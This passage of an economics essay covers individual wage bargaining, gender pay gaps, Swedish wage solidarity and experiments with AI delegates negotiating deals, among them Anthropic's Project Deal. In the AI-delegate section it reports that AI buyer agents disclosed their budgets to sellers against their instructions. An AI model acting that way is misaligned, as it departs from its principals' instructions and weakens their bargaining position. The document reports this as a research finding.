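| Another plant has offered her 24 dollars | 27.00 |
| She wrongly believes she could earn only 16 dollars elsewhere | 23.00 |
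| She is less willing to risk losing the deal | 23.33 |
| The plant opens at 22 dollars and she doesn't ask for more | 22.00 |
| She asks, but the plant gives her only 30 percent of the surplus | 23.00 |

The figure for risk comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem, which picks the wage that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For a worker who dislikes risk, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. A simple way to include this is to raise her gain to a power r, which is smaller the more she dislikes risk:

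$$(w-d)^{r}\,(p-w).$$

The wage that maximises this product gives her a share α = r/(1 + r) of the surplus. If risk doesn't bother her, r is 1 and she gets half. If r is one half, she gets a third, or 3.33 dollars on top of her outside option.

Three of the rows end at about 23 dollars, so an economist who sees only the final wage can't tell which cause was at work. The causes need different remedies. Publishing pay rates would help the machinist who is wrong about what she could earn elsewhere, but it might do nothing for the one whose employer gives her a smaller share. To separate the causes, researchers need to know what people asked for and what alternatives they had.

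### What German employers and workers reported

Caldwell and colleagues collected this kind of information from both managers and workers. They asked managers at the 772 German firms how much more a person could get than the firm would have offered based on "qualification/fit" alone. They also invited 135,000 full-time workers to describe their negotiations and received 9,756 usable replies, about 7,000 of them from people at the surveyed firms. Where firms consented, the researchers linked the answers to social security records of pay, occupation and past employers.

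At the surveyed firms, 78 percent of workers hold posts where individual bargaining is possible. Firms allow more of it in senior posts.

| | New entrants to the labour market | Experienced staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms willing to bargain | 55% | 85% | 95% |
| Typical room to adjust pay | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| Expected gap between the best and worst final offers to ten equally qualified candidates | 3% | 5% | 10% |

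The type of post is a better predictor of whether a firm will bargain than the firm's characteristics are. Nearly all firms would pay extra to fill a job that is hard to recruit for. Firms with a collective agreement were less flexible, although the agreement sets only minimum pay. The published shares imply that about 45 percent of firms with an agreement would bargain with new entrants, compared with about 60 percent of firms without one.

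Much of the bargaining happens before the employer names a figure. Some 57 percent of workers who had recently turned down an offer, and 74 percent of those who had accepted one, had first told the employer what salary they expected. Some 29 percent of firms require candidates to do this. The firms then tailor their opening offers, and 44 percent of them said that differences in those offers matter at least as much as the haggling that follows. About a third of applicants then ask for more. The typical request is 3 percent, and the typical gain is 1.5 percent. A survey of haggling alone would therefore miss part of the difference between two workers' pay.

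An outside offer can also raise the pay of a worker who turns it down. Among workers with a recent outside offer, 9 percent took it. Of those who stayed, about one in seven used the offer to get a raise from their current employer.

### Outside options and risk

To find out who bargains, Caldwell and colleagues compared people in the same occupation at the same workplace. The next table gives differences in percentage points. "Good outside options" is the difference between workers who said they could easily find an offer they preferred to their present job and those who said it would be difficult. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

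| | All workers | Good outside options | High tolerance of risk | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for more when hired | 36% | +8.7* | +5.2 | −7.5 |
| Asked and got more when hired | 26% | +6.7 | +7.5 | −6.8 |
| Asked for a raise in the last six months | 36% | +9.0* | +7.9* | −5.8* |
| Asked and got a raise | 28% | +7.7* | +8.5* | −6.4* |

Caldwell and colleagues conclude that outside options explain bargaining behaviour better than risk tolerance does. Outside options do explain asking for more money slightly better, but risk tolerance is at least as closely associated with getting it. The figures for hiring are also much less precise than those for raises, because they come from only about 850 people, compared with about 5,100.

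Workers rated their own outside options, so the ratings could partly reflect self-confidence. Caldwell and colleagues say that adjusting for confidence made little difference. They also use a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion: how well a worker's previous employer paid compared with other firms. Someone who arrives from a high-paying firm could have stayed there, so she has a better outside option than a colleague from a low-paying one.

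At firms that bargain, people whose previous employer paid 10 percent more earned about 0.5 percent more than colleagues in the same occupation. The previous employer had no detectable effect on current pay at firms that don't bargain. The effect on starting pay was larger, at about 2.3 percent where firms bargain and 0.9 percent where they don't. This fits the formula, in which a higher d raises the wage even though p stays the same. Alternatively, high-paying firms may train or select better workers, and firms that bargain may be better at noticing them.

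### Men and women doing the same job

Researchers often study individual bargaining by comparing men and women, partly because pay records nearly always include a worker's sex but rarely include how boldly the worker bargained or whether they had a rival job offer. Differences in boldness and rival offers can also lead two men to strike different bargains.

At German firms that bargained over pay with individual workers, women earned about 5 percent less than men in the same occupation and workplace, or 4.5 percent less after adjusting for hours worked, while firms that didn't bargain had no gap. The researchers estimate that bargaining accounts for 44 percent of the gender pay gap that remains at the surveyed firms after adjusting for age, experience, education, occupation and workplace.

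The finding of no gap at firms that don't bargain is uncertain because it comes from only 32 firms, and its margin of error runs from women earning about 5 percent less than men to about 7 percent more. The difference in the gap between these firms and those that bargain just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Other samples and measures of pay give a difference of 3 to 5 points, and Caldwell and colleagues report 3 in the published abstract. Firms also choose whether to bargain, so those that do may treat women differently in other ways.

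Women in the survey reported worse outside options and less tolerance of risk than men. When Caldwell and colleagues accounted for both, the gender difference in bargaining shrank by at most 15 percent. Women also didn't make up for the difference by negotiating harder over holidays or training.

Card, Cardoso and Kline (2015) looked more directly at the worker's share of the surplus in a study of Portugal, *Bargaining, Sorting, and the Gender Wage Gap*. They found that women receive only 90 percent of the extra pay that men get from working at a high-paying firm, so if moving to such a firm raises a man's pay by 10 percent, it raises a woman's by 9. They found the same gender difference in how much wages respond to changes in a firm's surplus over time. In the formula, women's α would be about a tenth lower than men's, but the result doesn't show whether women asked for less or employers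 conceded less.

### The gender gap after Act 10

Wisconsin's Act 10 is a better test of cause because the old agreements expired on different dates. In *Flexible Wages, Bargaining, and the Gender Gap*, Biasi and Sarsons (2020) compared male and female teachers with the same experience, qualifications and teaching assignment. Under the old agreements, the men and women earned the same. Five years after an agreement expired, the women earned 0.8 to 1 percent less, depending on the method. The upper figure is about 540 dollars a year.

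The gap was largest among newer teachers, at 1.5 percent for those with six years' experience or less and 0.7 percent for those with more than 21. Biasi and Sarsons write that a lasting gap would cost a woman a year's pay over a 35-year career. That looks too high, since a 1 percent gap over 35 years comes to about a third of a year's pay.

Seniority-pay districts also developed a gender pay gap, which reached 1.2 percent after five years, compared with 0.6 percent in flexible-pay districts, although the two figures are not statistically distinguishable. Seniority-pay districts still fixed a salary for each step, but the union could no longer stop them from placing one teacher on a higher step than another with the same record. Men were placed higher than women with similar experience, and the gap in these districts disappeared once Biasi and Sarsons accounted for this. A pay rule may therefore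 keep pay equal only if someone, such as a union, can enforce it.

Neither better teaching nor extra pay for coaching sports teams explains why men earned more. Women had slightly higher value-added, and the gap didn't change when Biasi and Sarsons adjusted for it or when they left coaches out.

Outside options may explain part of the gap. Teachers who never changed district still had a gap of 0.9 percent, so actual moves explain little of it. But the gap was larger in areas with more schools, where teachers can more easily threaten to leave. Men may have received more offers or used them more readily. The evidence on employers' demand for men is mixed. The gap was 2.3 percent in schools with the highest share of boys, who might benefit from male role models, but it was smaller in schools where male teachers were scarce.

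The gap also varied with the sex of the person in charge. In the working paper, it was 0.6 points larger in districts with a male superintendent, the official who decides pay, and 0.4 points larger in schools with a male principal, who evaluates teachers. There was no detectable gap under women in either role. In the abstract of the published version, Biasi and Sarsons (2022) say only that the gap was smaller under female leaders. Superintendents were not assigned at random, so districts led by women could differ in other ways.

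### Who asks, and who gets it

In 2020, Biasi and Sarsons emailed a survey to 39,081 Wisconsin teachers. They received 3,156 replies, which is about 8 percent, though they report a response rate of 13 percent. Among those who replied, 31 percent of the men and 22 percent of the women had negotiated over pay when they started their current job. Women who negotiated were about 10 percentage points less likely than men who negotiated to say that it had worked.

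Women who hadn't negotiated were more likely than men to say they would have felt uncomfortable doing so. They were also less likely to know what colleagues earned, even though Wisconsin publishes teachers' salaries. Neither this difference nor social skills, as measured by the survey, explained why women negotiated less. The setting mattered more, since women with a female superintendent were as likely as men to expect to negotiate in future.

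These answers suggest that reluctance to ask explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Based on the survey figures, about 25 percent of men and 16 percent of women negotiated successfully when hired. For that 9-point difference to produce an average pay gap of 1 percent, each success would have to raise pay by about 11 percent, but a typical German firm would adjust an experienced worker's pay by 7 percent at most. Men probably also won bigger raises when they asked, or got some without asking. Biasi and Sarsons couldn't test this because they couldn't link the survey answers to pay records.

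Kray, Kennedy and Lee (2024) report in *Now, Women Do Ask* that both men and women have become more likely to negotiate over time, and they call the belief that "women don't ask" outdated. They also found that this belief increases gender stereotyping and is linked to weaker support for equal pay laws. In the German and Wisconsin surveys, women still asked less often than men, but many women did ask, and fewer than half of the men did.

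### What happens when people know the going rate

A change to Hired.com, a recruitment website that mostly lists engineering jobs in the United States, shows how information can affect pay. Candidates on the site must state the salary they want. Firms see that figure beside the candidate's résumé and bid a salary before any interview. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, studied more than 110,000 candidates and 460,000 of these bids.

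Women asked for 2.9 percent less than men with comparable résumés, or about 3,830 dollars a year. Firms bid 2.2 percent less for them, and final offers were 1.4 percent lower. The gap in bids disappeared among candidates who had asked for the same salary, so firms on this site, at least, seem to have treated those men and women alike.

Until mid-2018, candidates typed the salary they wanted into an empty box. For software engineers in San Francisco, the site then began to fill in the box with the median bid that similar candidates had received over the previous year, though candidates could still change it. Women started asking for more, and the gender gaps in requests, bids and final offers fell to zero. Women didn't receive fewer bids or final offers as a result, so asking for more seems to have done little to hurt their chances.

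Roussille thinks women had most likely underestimated the market rate for their skills and the new figure corrected them. In the formula, this means they had been bargaining with too low a d. But the figure also gave people a starting point they could accept without having to think of a number or defend it, and this may have had its own effect. Because the site introduced the change for a whole group at once, Roussille had to compare requests before and after, without a randomly chosen group that still saw an empty box.

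The German survey suggests that some kinds of information help less. Caldwell and colleagues asked workers to imagine a job advertisement with a salary range, such as 90 to 120 percent of their current pay, and to say what they would ask for. Women named lower figures than men who saw the same kind of information, and were 6 percentage points less likely to ask for more than the top of the range. The results may differ because workers who see a range must still decide where in it they belong, which they don't have to do when they see a single figure for similar candidates.

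Laboratory experiments also give mixed results. Roussille cites a 2012 study by Mary Rigdon in which participants bargained over 20 dollars. Women at first asked for less than men, but asked for as much once they learned what others had demanded. She also cites work by Christine Exley, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, who found that pushing women to negotiate can leave them worse off. Some people may stay silent because they expect to lose, and advice to ask more often could hurt them.

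### How much this adds to the spread

Individual bargaining clearly can lead to unequal pay for equal workers, but the measured differences are small compared with the overall spread of wages. German firms expect a 5 percent gap between their best and worst offers to experienced candidates. Even if half the staff received the best offer and half the worst, this gap would add only about 0.0006 to the variance of log wages, which was 0.21 in the German sample used earlier. The 10 percent gap for managers would add about 0.002.

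The gender gap in Wisconsin also explains little of the spread in pay. Among teachers with the same credentials, the standard deviation of salaries rose by 670 dollars after Act 10, from about 5,300 dollars. A gap of 540 dollars between men and women would account for at most roughly 1 percent of the increase in variance. The rest came from pay differences among men and among women, some of which presumably rewarded better teaching.

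New Zealand's Employment Contracts Act of 1991 and Australia's individual workplace agreements both encouraged individual contracts nationwide. Their total effect is hard to measure because, as with Italy's *scala mobile*, researchers have few comparable workers under the old rules. Australian employers could also choose whether to offer individual agreements, which creates a selection problem. A simple comparison of pay before and after either reform would be weaker evidence than the comparisons made possible by Wisconsin's staggered dates.

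Bargaining may affect pay more over a career than the small figures for single offers suggest. A good bargainer can win a little more at every hiring and every raise, and these gains can compound. Economists usually treat the part of pay that workers carry from job to job as a measure of skill. That part accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in German wage inequality over several decades. Caldwell and colleagues found that workers for whom it was high were more likely to negotiate when hired, and asked for more relative to their current salary in the imaginary job application. Some of what economists count as skill may therefore be bargaining ability, but their data can't show how much.

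## Who gains at the bottom and who loses at the top

People who bargain well alone, or whose skills are scarce, seem to have the most to lose from a collective agreement. But an agreement can make pay more equal without cutting anyone's wage, so the common summary that collective bargaining lifts the weak and lowers the strong is not always right. If an agreement raises one worker's wage from $10 an hour to $13 and another's from $40 to $42, both get a raise, and the better-paid worker goes from earning 4 times as much as the other to about 3.2 times as much.

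### Smaller gains and actual losses

The table shows the pay premium from an agreement for workers at each expected wage, based on the 2018 estimates by Jäger and colleagues. It again assumes that expected wages are roughly normally distributed.

| Position on the scale of expected wages | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | +32% | +18% |
| 25th percentile | +26% | +17% |
| Median | +20% | +17% |
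| 75th percentile | +14% | +16% |
| 90th percentile | +9% | +15% |

If the median expected wage in the United States were 20 dollars an hour, the raises would be about 4.10 dollars at the 10th percentile, 4 dollars at the median and 2.80 dollars at the 90th. Under American agreements, low-paid workers thus gain more than high-paid workers even in dollars, but only slightly more than those in the middle. In Germany, the percentage raises are nearly equal, so better-paid workers gain more euros.

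A worker loses only if her premium is below zero. In the American estimates, the premium reaches zero at an expected wage 0.232/0.210, or 1.10, log units above the 25th percentile, about three times the pay at that percentile. Jäger and colleagues place this point at the 98th percentile. When they allow for spillovers, it rises above almost everyone's expected wage in the data, and in Germany they find no such point. On these estimates, high earners nearly always get a smaller raise rather than a pay cut.

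However, the estimates are averages for people of the same sex, schooling and experience, so they can hide individual losses. The five press operators in the earlier example earned 10, 11, 12, 16 and 21 dollars, an average of 14. Suppose a union wins a single rate of 16.80 dollars, 20 percent above that average. Four operators gain, but the best one loses a fifth of her pay. If all five have the same schooling and experience, the regression records only an average gain of 20 percent. The 98th percentile figure therefore doesn't mean that only 2 percent of covered workers lose. Expected wages account for less than a third of the variance of American pay, so losses like hers could be common.

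The sample also leaves out managers, so it says little about what an agreement would do to the pay of the very highest earners.

Some studies do find losses at the top, including Frandsen's 2010 study of close union elections, though he later found that the outcomes of such elections weren't random. In West Germany, Fitzenberger and colleagues estimated that where union membership was 10 percentage points higher, pay was 2.4 percent lower at the 90th percentile and 0.7 percent lower at the 10th, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. They ranked workers against others with similar characteristics and employers, so the 90th percentile here means someone paid unusually well for her background, such as the best press operator. This suggests that stronger German unions held down pay at the top without raising it at the bottom. But Fitzenberger and colleagues also cite an earlier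 German study in which the pay spread narrowed mostly at the bottom.

### Two simulations of full coverage

Jäger and colleagues simulated full coverage with both their methods, the regression on expected wages and the reweighting of actual wages. For the United States, the two methods agree about the upper half of the pay scale but not the lower half.

| | No coverage | Actual coverage | Full coverage |
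|---|---|---|---|
| United States, regression: 90/50 ratio | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| United States, regression: 50/10 ratio | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| United States, reweighting: 90/50 ratio | 2.58 | 2.49 | 2.06 |
| United States, reweighting: 50/10 ratio | 1.92 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Germany, reweighting: 90/50 ratio | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Germany, reweighting: 50/10 ratio | 1.68 | 1.73 | 1.83 |

One reason for the disagreement is that the regression model assumes a straight line. It multiplies every gap in log wages by the same number, 1 − κ, wherever on the scale the gap is. If R is the ratio of two workers' expected wages without an agreement, their ratio when both are covered is

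$$R_c = R^{\,1-\kappa} .$$

With κ at 0.21, a ratio of 1.60 becomes 1.45 and a ratio of 1.56 becomes 1.42, exactly as published. The model can't narrow one half of the scale without narrowing the other. If real agreements compressed only the upper half, the best-fitting line would still be flatter, so the simulation would show the lower half narrowing too.

Reweighting doesn't impose a line, so agreements can affect the two halves of the wage distribution differently. Suppose three workers earn 10, 20 and 50 dollars, and agreements raise the two lower wages by 20 percent but leave the highest unchanged. The wages become 12, 24 and 50. The ratio of the top wage to the middle one falls from 2.5 to 2.08, while the ratio of the middle wage to the bottom one stays at 2. Reweighting gives a similar result for the United States.

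The simulation also suggests the wage at the 90th percentile would stay roughly where it is. Average log pay rises by 0.17, and the median probably rises by at least that much, since the upper half gains less than the middle. The gap between the 90th percentile and the median shrinks by 0.19, which cancels most or all of the rise at the 90th percentile.

The methods also define low pay differently. The regression ranks people by expected wages, so those at the bottom are mostly young or have little schooling. Reweighting ranks them by actual wages, so the bottom also includes an experienced machinist whose employer pays her badly. Studies such as Card's that find larger union premiums for less skilled workers therefore don't show that the lowest-paid workers catch up with the middle.

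Reweighting matches covered and uncovered workers only on their expected wages, not their industry, so it might assign a restaurant worker without an agreement the pay of a covered warehouse worker with a similar background. A real restaurant agreement could be worth much less, or the restaurant might cut jobs, which neither method takes into account. The sample also excludes part-time workers, many of whom are badly paid.

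The American evidence therefore supports the claim that low-paid workers would earn more under an agreement if they kept their jobs. It is much weaker evidence that their pay would move closer to the median. In Germany, the reweighting suggests their pay would fall further behind the median, with the 50/10 ratio rising from 1.73 to 1.83.

Agreements also help the lowest paid only if employers obey them. Jäger and colleagues cite evidence that many Italian firms pay less than the agreed floor, though errors in recorded hours make this hard to measure. In South Africa, unions narrow pay within the formal sector, but about half the population has no formal job, which limits the effect on national inequality.

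### How high earners escape compression

Almost everywhere, agreements leave out some people at or near the top. The American exemption for managers also applies to supervisors, and many European agreements exclude managers and some other well-paid occupations. In Norway, coverage is 88 percent in the bottom third of expected wages, 89 percent in the middle third and 81 percent in the top third. An American employer who wants to pay an excellent operator more than the standard rate may be able to promote her to supervisor, which takes her out of the agreement.

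Workers who remain under an agreement may earn more than its wage floor. Suppose an agreement sets floors of 15 euros an hour for labourers and 20 for machinists. If an employer pays labourers 15 and machinists 26, the machinists earn 73 percent more, although their floor is only 33 percent higher. The next table shows the median cushions that Jäger and colleagues collected from data for various years between 2007 and 2018.

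| | Metal industry | All industries |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, North Rhine-Westphalia | 12.5 log points (13%) | |
| Germany, Baden-Württemberg | 17.5 log points (19%) | |
| Norway | 27.5 log points (32%) | 22.5 log points (25%) |
| Portugal | 27.5 log points (32%) | 12.5 log points (13%) |
| Italy | 37.5 log points (45%) | |
| Spain | 57.5 log points (78%) | 42.5 log points (53%) |

These figures show that employers have a lot of room to pay above the floor, but not whether high earners benefit most, because the published cushions aren't broken down by pay level. If every worker received the same percentage cushion, actual pay would be exactly as unequal as the floors. Cushions also vary within countries. Jäger and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Jung and Schnabel in which 43 percent of German employers with an agreement paid above it, by an average of only 4.4 percent.

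Cushions can also shrink when a union wins a higher floor. Fitzenberger and colleagues describe a Portuguese study by Cardoso and Portugal, in which stronger unions won higher floors but smaller cushions offset part of the gain. A worker who already earned well above the floor might therefore see little change in pay when it rose.

Some employees of covered firms have individual contracts. Fitzenberger and colleagues studied West German men in 2001 and estimated that, at a firm with average coverage, a man under an industry agreement earned about 10 percent less than a similar colleague on an individual contract. The gap averaged about 6 percent at the 10th percentile of pay among similar men and 12 percent at the 90th. Pay also varied much more among men on individual contracts, with a standard deviation of log wages of 0.42 versus 0.29 under industry agreements.

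The agreement could still benefit men who stayed outside it. In firms where the share of employees covered by an industry agreement was 10 percentage points higher, uncovered men earned 1.8 percent more and covered men 0.8 percent more. An engineer with an individual contract might therefore get the higher pay of a unionised firm without the pay compression.

That interpretation depends on the engineer being no more productive than his covered colleagues, which is doubtful. About half of the employees in the study worked at firms with more than 80 percent coverage, and another 40 percent at firms with no agreement. The men outside the agreement at covered firms were therefore a small group, and employers may have chosen them for abilities that aren't in the data. Fitzenberger and colleagues controlled for schooling, age, time at the firm and professional status, but acknowledge that hidden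 differences could remain.

High earners can also form their own union. *The Swedish Wage Structure* (Edin and Holmlund, 1995) describes three union confederations: LO for blue-collar workers, TCO for salaried staff, and SACO, whose members nearly all have a university education. A union of doctors doesn't have to give up part of its members' raise so that cleaners get more. Separate unions may weaken pay compression in other countries too. Jäger and colleagues cite a Brazilian study which found that the way workers sort into different unions offsets some of the narrowing of pay.

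### Wage solidarity in Sweden

Swedish unions tried to narrow pay differences across most of the economy, and high earners were unionised too. In 1991, 81 percent of Swedish employees belonged to a union, and graduates were about as likely to belong as anyone else.

The metalworkers' union asked LO to adopt a "socialist wage policy" in 1936, but LO then had little control over what its member unions negotiated. Two LO economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, later turned the idea into a programme. They wanted equal pay for equal work, whatever each firm could afford. A machinist at a struggling plant would earn as much as one at a profitable plant, and if the struggling plant had to close, the government would help its workers find new jobs. Machinists could still earn more than labourers. From the late 1960s, however, the policy largely came to mean narrowing pay differences in general.

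LO and SAF, the main employers' federation, held their first central wage round in 1952, and central negotiations became permanent in 1956. Edin and Holmlund write that SAF was keener than LO in 1952 because it hoped central bargaining would stop unions from trying to outdo one another's raises. *Origins of the Swedish Wage Bargaining Model* uses union papers from 1939 to 1959 to argue that historians have exaggerated the employers' role. It argues that a coordinated union wage policy only emerged as bargaining became centralised in the 1950s.

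Like Italy's *scala mobile*, the central agreements typically gave everyone the same cash raise, with something extra for workers below a certain wage. Local managers could then undo the narrowing of pay gaps. If workers on 20 and 40 kronor an hour each got 1 krona, a manager could restore the original ratio by giving the better-paid worker another krona, which put the two on 21 and 42. These extra local raises, which economists call wage drift, made up almost half of pay growth among private-sector blue-collar workers. The central agreements therefore included a guarantee that compensated workers who got little or no drift.

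The guarantee and the low-wage raises seem to have worked fairly well. Edin and Holmlund cite simulations by Douglas Hibbs, who calculated how much blue-collar pay gaps would have narrowed if everyone had followed the central agreements exactly. About 80 percent of that narrowing took place.

The table combines several of Edin and Holmlund's measures for the whole workforce. The graduate premium compares the pay of people with 16 and 12 years of schooling, and the last column gives the pay of 18- and 19-year-olds as a share of that of 35- to 44-year-olds.

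| | Standard deviation of log hourly pay | Graduate premium | Relative pay of teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 0.456 | 80% | 55% |
| 1974 | 0.359 | 33% | 56% |
| 1981 | 0.311 | 23% | 67% |
| 1984 | 0.305 | 22% | 66% |
| 1986 | 0.341 | 27% | 80% |
| 1988 | 0.368 | 24% | 76% |
| 1991 | 0.356 | 29% | 74% |

Pay differences in Sweden narrowed in both halves of the pay scale. By 1984, a Swedish worker at the 90th percentile earned about twice as much as one at the 10th, while among American men the ratio was almost four to one. The narrowing began later than central bargaining did. Using new wage data, Molinder found in *Wage differentials, economic restructuring and the solidaristic wage policy in Sweden* that inequality was stable until the late 1960s, which fits the later shift in wage policy towards narrowing pay in general.

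Graduates' separate unions did not prevent a large loss in relative pay. Edin and Holmlund calculated the after-tax return on a man's university education, treating the pay he gave up while studying as an investment. This return fell from 11.9 percent a year in 1968 to 0.5 percent in 1981, though they left out student grants, which would raise it. These figures are about relative pay, so they don't show whether graduates earned less than they would have without the unions. But they do suggest that people can also avoid compression by not training for well-paid jobs. University enrolment fell during most of the 1970s, while the return was falling.

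The unions may not have caused all of this. The ratio of graduates to workers with three years of upper secondary school rose from 0.48 in 1971 to 0.90 in the mid-1980s. A larger supply of graduates would lower their relative pay even without unions. The ratio then fell to 0.80 by 1991, and graduates' relative pay rose again. Teenagers' relative pay also rose when there were fewer of them. Edin and Holmlund conclude that supply and demand can account for much of the change in the pay of graduates and young people, but some of their estimates rely on only seven years of data.

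Supply is a weaker explanation for the narrowing among similar workers. Among people of the same sex, schooling and experience, the standard deviation of log pay fell from 0.353 in 1968 to 0.246 in 1984. Edin and Holmlund see no obvious supply explanation for this and think union pressure plausibly narrowed pay among blue-collar workers. Solidarity seems to have had the most effect on pay differences that the market was not already widening or narrowing.

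The system came under strain in 1980, when Sweden had its largest labour conflict in decades. The economist Henry Ohlsson considers the conflict the beginning of the end for central bargaining. Employers' lockouts accounted for more than 90 percent of the lost workdays, and the average affected worker lost about six days. Engineering employers had complained for years that the central agreements left them too little flexibility, and critics of the system wanted more pay for skilled workers. In 1983, the engineering employers' association bypassed LO and SAF and signed a separate agreement with the metalworkers' union, which had proposed the solidarity policy in 1936.

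Hibbs and Locking's *Wage Dispersion and Productive Efficiency* (2000) helps explain the employers' objections. They found that narrowing pay gaps between industries seems to have helped productivity, as Rehn and Meidner had hoped, but found no sign that narrowing gaps within workplaces did. An engineering firm that had to pay skilled and unskilled staff similar wages may have got little in return.

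It is less clear how much the high-wage workers contributed to the break. The metalworkers' union had to agree to the separate deal, and skilled members stood to gain from it, but Edin and Holmlund describe the employers as the driving force. There is more direct evidence of resistance in Denmark. Nordics.info's *Solidaristic wage policy* reports that wildcat strikes there, especially in the skilled trades, pushed local pay above the agreed rates in the 1970s.

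After 1983, Swedish pay became less equal again. The standard deviation in the table rose by 17 percent between 1984 and 1991, though it remained well below its 1968 level. Among private-sector blue-collar workers, the log gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles shrank by 15 percent from 1970 to 1983, then grew by 6 percent over the next seven years. Most of the rise in the table came between 1984 and 1986, when the survey's sampling method also changed, but a separate survey based on tax records shows a similar increase.

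The end of central bargaining probably explains only part of this. In data from employers, the narrowing was already slowing in the late 1970s. Edin and Holmlund also tested whether wages in each industry followed its profits more closely after 1983, as one would expect once industries bargained separately. Wages did follow profits more closely, but the effect was small, and regional wages became no more responsive to local unemployment and vacancies. Pay gaps have widened further since 1990, but according to nordics.info they are still modest compared with those in most rich countries.

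## Which individual advantages remain when AI delegates negotiate

A collective agreement narrows the spread of pay by replacing many separate bargains with one. If each worker had a personal AI delegate, the bargains would stay separate and only the negotiator would change. Recent experiments in which AI models haggle on people's behalf give some idea of which differences between people would remain.

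### What a delegate can fix

In the earlier formula, a machinist earns her outside option d plus a share α of the surplus. She produces 30 dollars an hour and could earn 20 elsewhere. The table shows what happens to the second machinist if everyone has an identical delegate that wins half the surplus.

| What differs for the second machinist | Bargaining for herself | With the same delegate as everyone else |
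|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Another plant has offered her 24 dollars | 27.00 | 27.00 |
| She wrongly believes she could earn only 16 dollars elsewhere | 23.00 | 25.00, if the delegate finds the true figure |
| She is less willing to risk losing the deal | 23.33 | 23.33 to 25.00, depending on her instructions |
| The plant opens at 22 dollars and she doesn't ask for more | 22.00 | 25.00 |
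| She asks, but the plant gives her only 30 percent of the surplus | 23.00 | 23.00 to 25.00, depending on the plant |

Failing to ask for more pay is the easiest problem to fix. Only about a third of German applicants asked for more than their first offer, and a delegate can ask every time. An AI adviser might achieve less, because people can ignore its advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI model as their adviser, coach or delegate. The model's proposals created more joint gains than people's own did, but people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored the model's proposals. Delegating avoided this, and there is suggestive evidence that it left people better off. If everyone's delegate asked for more, though, employers might make lower first offers to leave room for increases. Workers who don't ask for more now would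 still catch up with those who do, partly because those who do would lose their advantage.

A delegate can also look up what similar workers earn, as Hired.com did for its candidates. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (*The Coasean Singularity?*, 2025) suggest that AI agents could draw on millions of past transactions, so that someone who buys a house once a decade could bargain like someone who buys one every day.

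But a delegate may give information away. *Is Agentic AI Good at the Art of the Deal*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarises research in which AI buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, against their instructions. If a machinist's delegate reveals that she would accept 20 dollars, the plant has little reason to offer 25.

A delegate can spare people the dread of negotiating, but their aversion to risk is harder to deal with. A machinist with no savings may have good reason to tell her delegate to take a safe offer, and a delegate that follows her instructions will then settle for less.

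It is also unclear whether a delegate could overcome an employer's reluctance to concede. Shahidi and colleagues mention that people sometimes use an agent to hide their identity. That could help in an online sale, but an employer eventually finds out who it is hiring.

### Why outside options still matter

The formula can be rearranged as

$$w = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)\,d .$$

If two machinists are equally productive and have the same delegate, the gap between their wages is 1 − α times the gap between their outside options, where α is the workers' share of the surplus. Outside options therefore affect pay most where employers are strongest. With an even split, a 4-dollar difference in outside options becomes a 2-dollar difference in pay. If delegates won workers 70 percent of the surplus, the pay difference would shrink to 1.20 dollars. If employers had the better delegates and workers got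 only 30 percent, it would grow to 2.80 dollars.

A delegate can look for other jobs only among those that exist. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to start negotiations earlier and conduct many at once, because an agent's time costs so little. This would help a machinist in a city with ten plants more than one in a town with a single plant, so it could widen the gap between them.

An experiment with AI buyers suggests another way that outside options matter. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with a high budget conceded more readily than those with a low one. Gilbert + Tobin report that users with high budgets paid 10 percent more on average for the same products. A worker is in the equivalent position when the lowest wage she would accept is low. If workers' delegates behave the same way, a machinist with poor alternatives could lose both because her outside option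 is worse and because her delegate settles sooner.

### Project Deal

Delegates may also differ from each other. *Project Deal* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in a small market for second-hand goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each 100 dollars to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write each delegate's instructions. The delegates then posted listings and haggled for a week on Slack, an office messaging system, without consulting anyone.

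Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know about this difference, and they learned which version was real only after completing a survey. The real version was one of the all-Opus ones. Its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then exchanged the goods.

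In the mixed versions, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. They also got better prices with Opus, but Anthropic gives several figures for this, and they measure different things.

| Comparison | Price difference |
|---|---|
| 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed version and Haiku sold in the other | Opus got $3.64 more |
| The same item across all four versions, allowing for the buyer's model | Opus sellers got $2.68 more |
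| The same item across all four versions, allowing for the seller's model | Opus buyers paid $2.45 less |
| Opus selling to Haiku ($24.18), compared with Opus selling to Opus ($18.63) | $5.55 more |
| One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller ($65 with Opus selling, $38 with Haiku) | $27 more |

The $2.68 and $2.45 figures are probably the best guide, because they draw on the most deals and account for the models on both sides. They are about 13 and 12 percent of the average price of $20.05. The $5.55 gap is a difference between simple averages, so it may partly reflect which goods each pair traded. Even the adjusted figures could overstate Opus's skill at haggling, as Anthropic acknowledges, because Opus may also have found better opportunities.

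The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* gives all of these comparisons. Practical Ecommerce gives the $2.68 and $2.45 gaps but suggests that Opus didn't necessarily complete significantly more transactions. In Anthropic's analysis, however, the difference of two deals per person is highly significant. The result that narrowly missed significance was that an item was 7 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was offering it.

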